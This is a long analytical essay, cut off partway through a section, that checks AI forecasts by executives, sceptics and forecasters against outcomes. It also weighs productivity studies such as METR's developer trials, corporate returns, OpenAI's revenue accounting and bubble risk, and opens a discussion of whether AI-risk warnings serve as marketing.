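In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. He expected programmers to go on deciding what to build and whether the design was secure.

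If he meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast was too optimistic, but not absurdly so. A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90%. By May 2026 the company-wide figure was above 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in 2026.

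If he meant all programmers, he was much further off. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* covers more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, when his "essentially all" prediction was due to come true. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said agents had written about 47% of their code, and only about 22% put the figure above 80%. Both companies sell tools to programmers, and both relied on developers' own estimates.

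AI's average share of each developer's code can also be very different from its share of all code. Suppose one programmer writes 1,000 lines by hand while another's AI agents produce 8,000. (Anthropic says its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024.) AI's share averages 50% across the two programmers, but AI wrote 89% of the lines.

The blogger John Gruber had saved Amodei's forecast, expecting to laugh at it a year later. Instead, he concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code, and that Amodei's mistake was being too facile. Gruber's estimate is a guess, but doubters rarely check a forecast on its due date and change their minds.

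Amodei has been less careful about his own record. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Saying that a missed forecast came true is worse than missing it. Redwood's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, interprets it as giving roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. On that reading, its Brier score is 0.42, which is poor but not unusual.

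Two more of Amodei's forecasts are still open. In January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure covers research as well as programming, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast will come true, but it makes it look unlikely that AI will do all of software engineering by January 2027.

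In the other forecast, from the March 2025 talk, Amodei expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any job a person can do remotely, within two to perhaps four years. Very few executives attach probabilities to their forecasts, but he put this one at 70 or 80%. At the midpoint of 75%, his Brier score will be 0.06 if the forecast comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

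### Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk's record is worse. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla now targets 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Musk also said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) rightly counts as a miss.

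According to the same article, Sam Altman wrongly expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce in 2025. But in January 2025 Altman wrote only that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. By September Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, so he can reasonably claim that agents did join the workforce. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and this came true with OpenAI's mathematical proofs.

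Mark Zuckerberg made a more cautious prediction, one that would be hard to prove wrong. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him as saying that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe" half of the development on a single project.

### The sceptics' forecasts

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and opened it with Hinton's remark about radiologists. He set no date, and wrote only that deep learning may already be reaching the limits of scale. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and models have improved enormously since. Marcus can reply that he meant a wall in reliability, and models do still make things up. But anyone who based their plans on the title in 2022 would have badly underestimated how much models would improve.

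He has done better when predicting what would happen by a given date. In early 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no solution to models making up facts, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025, and most of the rest came true. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is harder to defend, because OpenAI announced o3 that December.

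In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would not be able to do three of five tasks by 2029, but Musk didn't accept. One task was to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI's models did this within a day for their proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Another was to cook competently in a stranger's kitchen. Marcus has a separate bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both camps should make more forecasts like this, because the fixed tasks and deadline ensure that one side will turn out to be wrong.

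In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. Readers typed the sentence into ChatGPT, which interpreted it correctly. Chomsky's deeper argument, that we can learn nothing from such programs about how people acquire language, doesn't depend on this example.

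### People who forecast for a living

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He says he had meant to continue it to AGI but "chickened out". Williams thinks the scenario has held up surprisingly well. Some advances came sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero roughly reached that level in 2022.

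One accurate scenario might be luck. If a hundred people had written one in 2021, readers today would mostly hear about the most accurate. Kokotajlo's next prediction is a fairer test, because people were already paying attention when he made it. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

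AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace of real progress at about 65% of the scenario's. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's multiplied by twelve) at $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The group had meanwhile dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been a conspicuous miss. It disclosed this and also dropped predictions about computing power that had mostly been on schedule, but part of the apparent improvement may come from the change.

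They also admit that some predictions failed. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. An outsider's scorecard from April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as too early to test.

This is a good record for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, but it covers the easier part of the forecast. The scenario places its explosive progress in 2027, and its earlier predictions could be right even if that progress never happens.

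Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was further off about revenue. In 2024 he predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* gave $60 billion as the most generous estimate for March 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* also found revenue well below his forecast, but treated his forecast of AGI by 2027 as still open.

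Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 in January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her software forecasts felt "much too conservative", and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was about a working week, or 40 hours. Her original median was therefore too low, but the correction now looks too high, with less than a month left. (METR has changed its tasks since January, so neither comparison is exact.)

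Cotra also predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. She listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and expected to be right on about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, which OpenAI's models have almost certainly done. She gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully replace the technical staff at the leading company. Judging by Anthropic's 26%, this probably won't happen by New Year.

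Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed a lot. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how people's expected dates moved earlier in early 2025 and much later by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its forecasts earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. It is sensible to change a forecast in response to new evidence, but forecasts that shift by years within months need wide margins of error.

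### Do sceptics and the industry make different mistakes?

One popular theory is that sceptics are wrong about what AI can do and the industry is wrong about how quickly people will put it to use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said something similar, that models get more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. Chomsky's sentence and Amodei's 90% both fit this theory, at least if Amodei meant all programmers.

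Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a better test, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. The 421 participants were mostly believers in fast progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
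| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

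The optimists' forecasts of capability were about right, but they greatly underestimated revenue, an error the theory does not predict. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure the organisers had given them. But the tripling that the more bullish participants expected would have brought revenue to only about $19 billion, even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue.

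Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, because a fairly small number of programmers can spend a great deal while most offices carry on as before. The optimists did overestimate how much the public would care about AI. Public concern was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*, according to its authors. The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the theory, that enthusiasts expect AI to change society at large sooner than it does. They have not consistently overestimated what customers will pay.

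The industry also makes plenty of mistakes about capability. Musk's cars failed to drive themselves because the software wasn't good enough, not because customers were slow to buy it. Marcus, a sceptic, has been wrong about money. He admits that inflated valuations lasted far longer than he expected.

The most absolute claims did worst in both camps. Predictions that AI would write "essentially all" code, that chatbots would be smarter than humans, that radiologists would no longer be needed and that deep learning was hitting a wall were all wrong or very premature. This is partly because a sweeping claim has more ways to be wrong.

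These well-known cases are not a random sample. People remember them because the predictions were very wrong, like Hinton's about radiologists, or very right, like Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Speakers also choose their own best predictions to mention. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that models would earn billions within five years and help people write code. He may well have predicted this, but his audience had no list of the predictions from 2019 that he didn't mention.

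Tournaments avoid that problem, but as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, their clear-cut questions leave out much of the messiness of real decisions. A good short-term record also may not carry over to the largest questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100.

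The next batch of that tournament's questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. One philosopher's judgment is an odd test, but it makes clear who decides the outcome, which most predictions of AGI don't.

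## Do users, firms and investors get what they were promised?

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even most optimists forecast, but revenue doesn't measure what customers get for their money. A programmer might happily pay for a tool that makes work more pleasant but no faster.

### Slower with AI, but convinced of being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed jobs that needed doing on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 jobs. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

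The jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), so a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Among outside experts, economists predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

Fixing the list of jobs before the coin toss matters because AI can raise some measures of output without getting more work done. Several earlier field studies counted lines of code or the number of changes programmers submitted, which can rise when AI writes wordier code or splits one job into three. Other studies timed people on artificial exercises. In one, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but the exercise was to write a very basic web server, and AI training data contains many examples of those.

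The trial also had limits. It included only sixteen people, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. They knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, so an assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would slow the same people down.

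Those later models now exist, so the 19% is mostly of historical interest. The gap of 39 percentage points between what happened and what the programmers believed is more likely to matter today. METR also relied on the programmers to report their hours, but noting how long a job took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken another way, and METR had screen recordings of much of the work.

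### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly to explain why they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
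|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance alone could explain the apparent savings. The larger problem is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

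Suppose a programmer has two jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, the first would take nine and a half hours and the second two, saving 42.5% of the total time. But if the programmer submits only the first job, the trial will record a saving of 5%. One participant told METR that they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

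METR (2026) gives other reasons for caution. METR had cut the programmers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. One programmer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one job while working on another, and couldn't say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

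That is probably right, though the refusals only show what programmers believe about AI, and in the first trial their beliefs were badly wrong. A blogger who writes as TFD reanalysed the data to see how far those beliefs could be trusted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on jobs where the programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, but the gains were modest even where they expected a lot. TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing people and jobs, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and got about 20%. The true saving could be higher still, because the missing jobs may be unlike anything in the data.

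In November METR tried a design that avoids the problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with one task, and it did not compare either model with working without AI.

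Coding agents may speed up work but cause problems later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people with agents did better on a first programming task but understood their code less well. When they then had to extend the code without an agent, they did no better than people who had never had one, though they still preferred the agents.

### Seven hours a week

Scientists also say that AI saves them time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day. Most of the survey team work for Google, which sells AI to scientists.

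Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week. The figure may be accurate, but nobody timed the scientists. Each had to estimate the saving by imagining a week without AI. METR's programmers also estimated their own saving, and reported 20% when they had in fact lost time. That result shows that the scientists' figure can't be taken at face value, but not that it is wrong by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

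The survey's less flattering answers are easier to believe. Many of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and that they spent substantial time checking AI output.

In a trial from December, reported in *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Six months after the start, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

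Six months is short for social science, where a paper can take years, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers. The control group could also use AI, and a quarter of them used it to clean data, compared with about a third of those with free access. The trial therefore tested the effect of a free subscription rather than of AI itself. But Anthropic had reason to hope for more papers, which makes its report of no increase more credible.

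Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and found that they produced more research than those who hadn't. An advertisement based on this result could be true and still lead readers to credit the agents, when productive researchers may simply be quicker to try new tools.

### The 95% figure

The most quoted statistic about AI in business is that 95% of projects fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. They based this on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers at conferences, and a review of more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public.

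The figure applies to tools built for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use successfully. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profits. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot and so could not have failed at one. Among organisations that did run a pilot, 25% succeeded.

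The same report has much better figures for general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Half of the organisations had tried them and 40% had put them into use, so 80% of those that tried them went on to use them. Workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal AI accounts for their jobs. Any benefit from that would be hard to find in a company's accounts, especially if workers used the time saved to finish early.

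Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School and other critics complained that the report gives no clear basis for its headline. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and this sample was not random. Challapally and colleagues warned that their figures were only "directionally accurate". They also had a stake in the answer, since they concluded that companies need agents that remember and learn, which is close to what NANDA works on.

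The claim that "95% of AI projects fail" is thus an exaggeration, though critics of AI hype have repeated it. The weaker claim that few companies had a custom-built AI tool that visibly raised profits by mid-2025 is plausible. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a far better sample of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or their number of employees over the previous three years.

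### No payoff outside technology?

On 24 October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, similarly claimed in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slok compared the seven biggest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising among the seven and flat among the rest, according to Lichtenberg's *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026). Slok also found no effect on national productivity growth.

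Flat margins are weaker evidence than "zero payoff" suggests. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices, and customers will benefit while margins stay the same. Flat margins also don't show what margins would have been without AI. The firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise their productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in interest rates, tariffs and energy prices.

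Slok's evidence does show that AI is not yet doing a big share of the work at ordinary companies. If it were, revenue per worker should have changed. He adds that these companies have begun to treat AI spending as a cost to cut.

Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) reports early productivity gains from AI and connects them to "organization capital", roughly the value of a firm's know-how and ways of working. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman also found slower employment growth in the non-manufacturing industries where more firms use AI. This suggests that AI is having some effect outside the technology sector, though not the benefit most people expected. But the finding is a correlation, and industries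 in trouble may both cut staff and try AI.

### Where the time goes

Programmers are the heaviest users of AI agents, so any gain should appear in software first. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

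Much less of this reached software users. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code with the latest tools, but 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no rise in total app use.

They explain the gap with the idea of a weak link. Software needs people to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, and AI's output can't easily replace that work. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A high value means that a firm can use more of one input and do without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort, which is low. A standard formula for output with two equally important inputs, A for AI and H for human effort, is:

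Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, which is the most it can rise however large A becomes. These figures assume equal weights for simplicity, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A company could therefore replace an agent that had doubled in productivity with one ten times as productive as that and see little further increase in output.

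Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about the whole economy. Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. In a made-up example where discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times as fast shortens the whole process from 12 years to 8.4. Further improvements in discovery could save at most another 0.4 years, so any larger gain would have to come from faster trials. Kapoor and colleagues think most people end the analysis too early, before asking whether testing could be made faster without becoming less safe.

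AI can therefore improve quickly even while its diffusion, or spread into ordinary use, is slow. A developer can release a better model to everyone on the same day, but each hospital or bank then has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Electricity similarly took decades to raise factory productivity much. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came only after they redesigned their buildings to give each machine its own motor.

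However, the argument tends to blame institutions for delays that may be the product's fault. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that had yet to start, using a sample of 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times. Code review had become the bottleneck, as the theory predicts. But after firms adopted agents, a larger share of code changes also needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. So part of the delay probably comes from code that needs more fixing, and a better model could reduce that part without any change in the firm. Hong's finding that even the best models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee also fits this explanation.

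The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Adoption could speed up suddenly once models become reliable enough if they are the obstacle, but if institutions are, it will stay slow whatever the next model can do. Codreanu partly supports both explanations in an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), saying discovery is still held up by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". Some of those tasks, such as running a physical experiment, would take time however capable the model.

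### OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In October Axios reported that the figure was $20 billion lower. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune.

Sources said that the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. In an invented example, a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes $30 on to OpenAI. OpenAI can report $100 of revenue and treat the other $70 as a cost, or report only its own $30. Its profit is the same either way. Accounting rules allow the larger figure when the seller controls the service until the customer receives it, but companies with similar arrangements can reach different answers. One company's full sales aren't comparable with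 another's share, and a reader who saw only "$70 billion" could not have known whether it meant full sales or OpenAI's share.

The $50 billion is also an annualised figure, and OpenAI has never taken in that much in a year. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies costs of about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Adjusted losses usually exclude some expenses, such as staff pay in shares, so the full loss was probably larger.

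OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", which is true over the year. Two flat months after such a rise may mean little, but they are awkward for OpenAI because its spending makes sense only if the growth continues.

### Zitron's case and the best reply

Zitron has argued for years that these businesses can't cover their costs. OpenAI's third-quarter results fit that argument, since the company paid out two dollars for each one it received and investors supplied the difference. The companies building data centres also need a return. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest about $765 billion in AI in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, its owners have to earn about $153 billion a year to recover that investment, before paying for electricity or staff. That is about three times OpenAI's entire revenue, and investment in later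 years will add to the amount they need to earn.

Some of what that spending buys will last longer than five years, since buildings outlive chips. Other companies also earn money from AI. Google and Meta, for instance, can use it to sell advertising without reporting that revenue separately. Zitron objects that this makes their AI revenue impossible to check. He has a point, but unreported revenue isn't necessarily small.

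The best reply concerns the losses themselves. Dario Amodei set it out in a 2025 interview, using round numbers to illustrate. A company spends $100 million training a model, and the next year the model brings in $200 million. In that same year the company spends $1 billion on training a successor, which then brings in $2 billion while the company spends $10 billion on a third. The accounts look terrible:

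| Year | Revenue | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Yet each finished model earned twice what it cost to train. The example leaves out the cost of running the models for customers. On this view, the loss is an investment in something bigger, and the company could become profitable whenever it chose to stop growing.

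Zitron's side has a good answer to this. A company that stops training new models may soon lose its customers to one that continues. In that case training is a running cost, as reporting is for a newspaper. The falling prices Marcus points to make the problem worse, because a company has to earn back what it spent on a model before a rival offers one as good for less.

So the dispute depends on how long a finished model keeps earning money, and whether it earns more than it costs to train and run. Those figures are mostly known only to the companies. Revenue that nearly triples in a year supports Amodei's view that customers keep wanting more. Zitron is right that OpenAI still depends on investors' patience, which can run out even when a company is growing fast. Neither Amodei nor Zitron has shown what will happen in three years, although Zitron often writes as if he had.

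Professional investors have become more doubtful about AI spending. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers for November 2026, a record net 38% said that companies were investing too much in AI (the share who said too much minus the share who said too little). Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, adds that 52% expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. Fund managers are often wrong about such things, but their doubts are unlikely to come from wanting the investment to fail.

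### Bubbles and working technology

People call almost any fast rise in prices a bubble. Wang and Chen use the economists' narrower definition, in which the price P of a share has two parts:

P = F + B

F is what the company's future profits are worth today, and B is the bubble, the extra that people pay because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Investors will hold the bubble only if they expect it to return as much as they could earn elsewhere. If that return is 10% a year, B has to grow by 10% a year. If they also think there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst and leave nothing, B has to grow by 37.5% in each year that it survives (1.10 / 0.80 = 1.375). So a bubble can grow very fast even when every investor knows it may burst.

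Shares can be overpriced even if the technology works. If a company's future profits are worth $100 a share and the shares sell for $250, the price can fall by 60% without anything going wrong with its products. Overpricing is hard to identify in advance because nobody can observe what the future profits are worth. An analyst who thinks the price is too high may have underestimated them.

Investors can be right that a technology will spread and still lose money on its shares. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850, while the railway network tripled in length over roughly the same years. When the American internet boom ended, the Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while the share of American adults who were online rose from about half to about 60%. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the internet, now has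 about three times the revenue it had in 2000, but its shares took until December 2025 to return to their March 2000 peak.

AI could follow the same course, or a worse one. Railway lines lasted for generations, whereas AI chips go out of date within years, so a crash would leave less behind. A crash could also slow technical progress if companies could no longer afford to train new models. But it would not show whether existing models can prove theorems or find bugs.

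Wang and Chen concluded in May that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in areas such as private AI companies, thinly profitable app makers and speculative data centres. They considered the big makers of chips and other infrastructure better supported because they have real revenue. Nvidia, for example, reported $81.6 billion for a single quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres. But Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' investment, and it would lose many orders if the AI companies and data centres that Wang and Chen think are overvalued ran out of money. The infrastructure makers are therefore more exposed to the bubbles than Wang and Chen's conclusion suggests.

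Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they cite revenue as proof that the technology does what its makers claim. Customers who buy a product expect something from it, and those who keep buying probably get something, but their purchases don't show which claims are true. A company could earn billions from programmers who find its agent useful while its claims about legal work or medicine are false. Some customers also buy for poor reasons. Stringham, who helps medium-sized companies adopt AI, says he sees too many budgets driven by press releases and the fear of falling behind. Customers can also pay years before finding out whether a product works, like the Tesla owners who bought "Full Self-Driving" in advance for cars that still can't drive themselves.

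## Are warnings about dangerous AI a form of marketing?

Some of the most alarming statements about AI come from the people who sell it. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk of human extinction as high as 20%. Companies don't usually talk about their own products this way, and some critics think these warnings are a sales pitch. Their reasoning has three steps:

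1. Only a very powerful system could be that dangerous, so a warning about the danger also tells people that the system is powerful.
2. AI companies gain when investors and customers believe this. They gain again if the warnings lead to safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.
3. The warnings are therefore advertising.

Bender and Hanna make this argument in *The AI Con*. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes their view that for some people who sign statements about AI risk, the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment or research money. They name Musk and Altman, but accept that other signatories are sincere. The science writer Adam Becker thinks that even people who sincerely predict doom serve the same interests as those who promise that AI will solve every problem. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the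 point about rivals from inside the industry in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in a few companies' hands. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was giving its models away and would have had to follow such rules.

At least one company has used the danger of AI in an advertisement. In a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's assistant Alexa+, the actor Chris Hemsworth worries that it will murder him, and the commercial shows it doing so in several ways. Amazon evidently didn't think this would put buyers off. But the commercial makes fun of the fear, so it is poor evidence that serious warnings help sell products.

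Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to describe critics who are too credulous about what a technology can do. This is a different problem from using warnings as marketing, though people often mention the two together. For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can steer people's behaviour at will accepts what those companies tell advertisers. A Vice podcast later applied the idea to predictions that AI will kill everyone. Kou and colleagues use the term for criticism that focuses on models that "work too well" when many still fail at basic tasks.

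Criti-hype thus exaggerates how well something works, and an honest outsider, such as an academic with no investors, can make that mistake. The marketing argument is about motive. A company could issue an accurate warning purely to impress investors.

The third step of the marketing argument also goes further than the first two justify, because a company can both believe a warning and profit from it. The claim that the warnings are only advertising is testable. If it were true, people with nothing to sell wouldn't share the fears, companies would keep quiet when a warning was likely to hurt their business, and the dangers wouldn't appear.

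### People with nothing to sell

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, whose incomes didn't depend on OpenAI's valuation, also signed.

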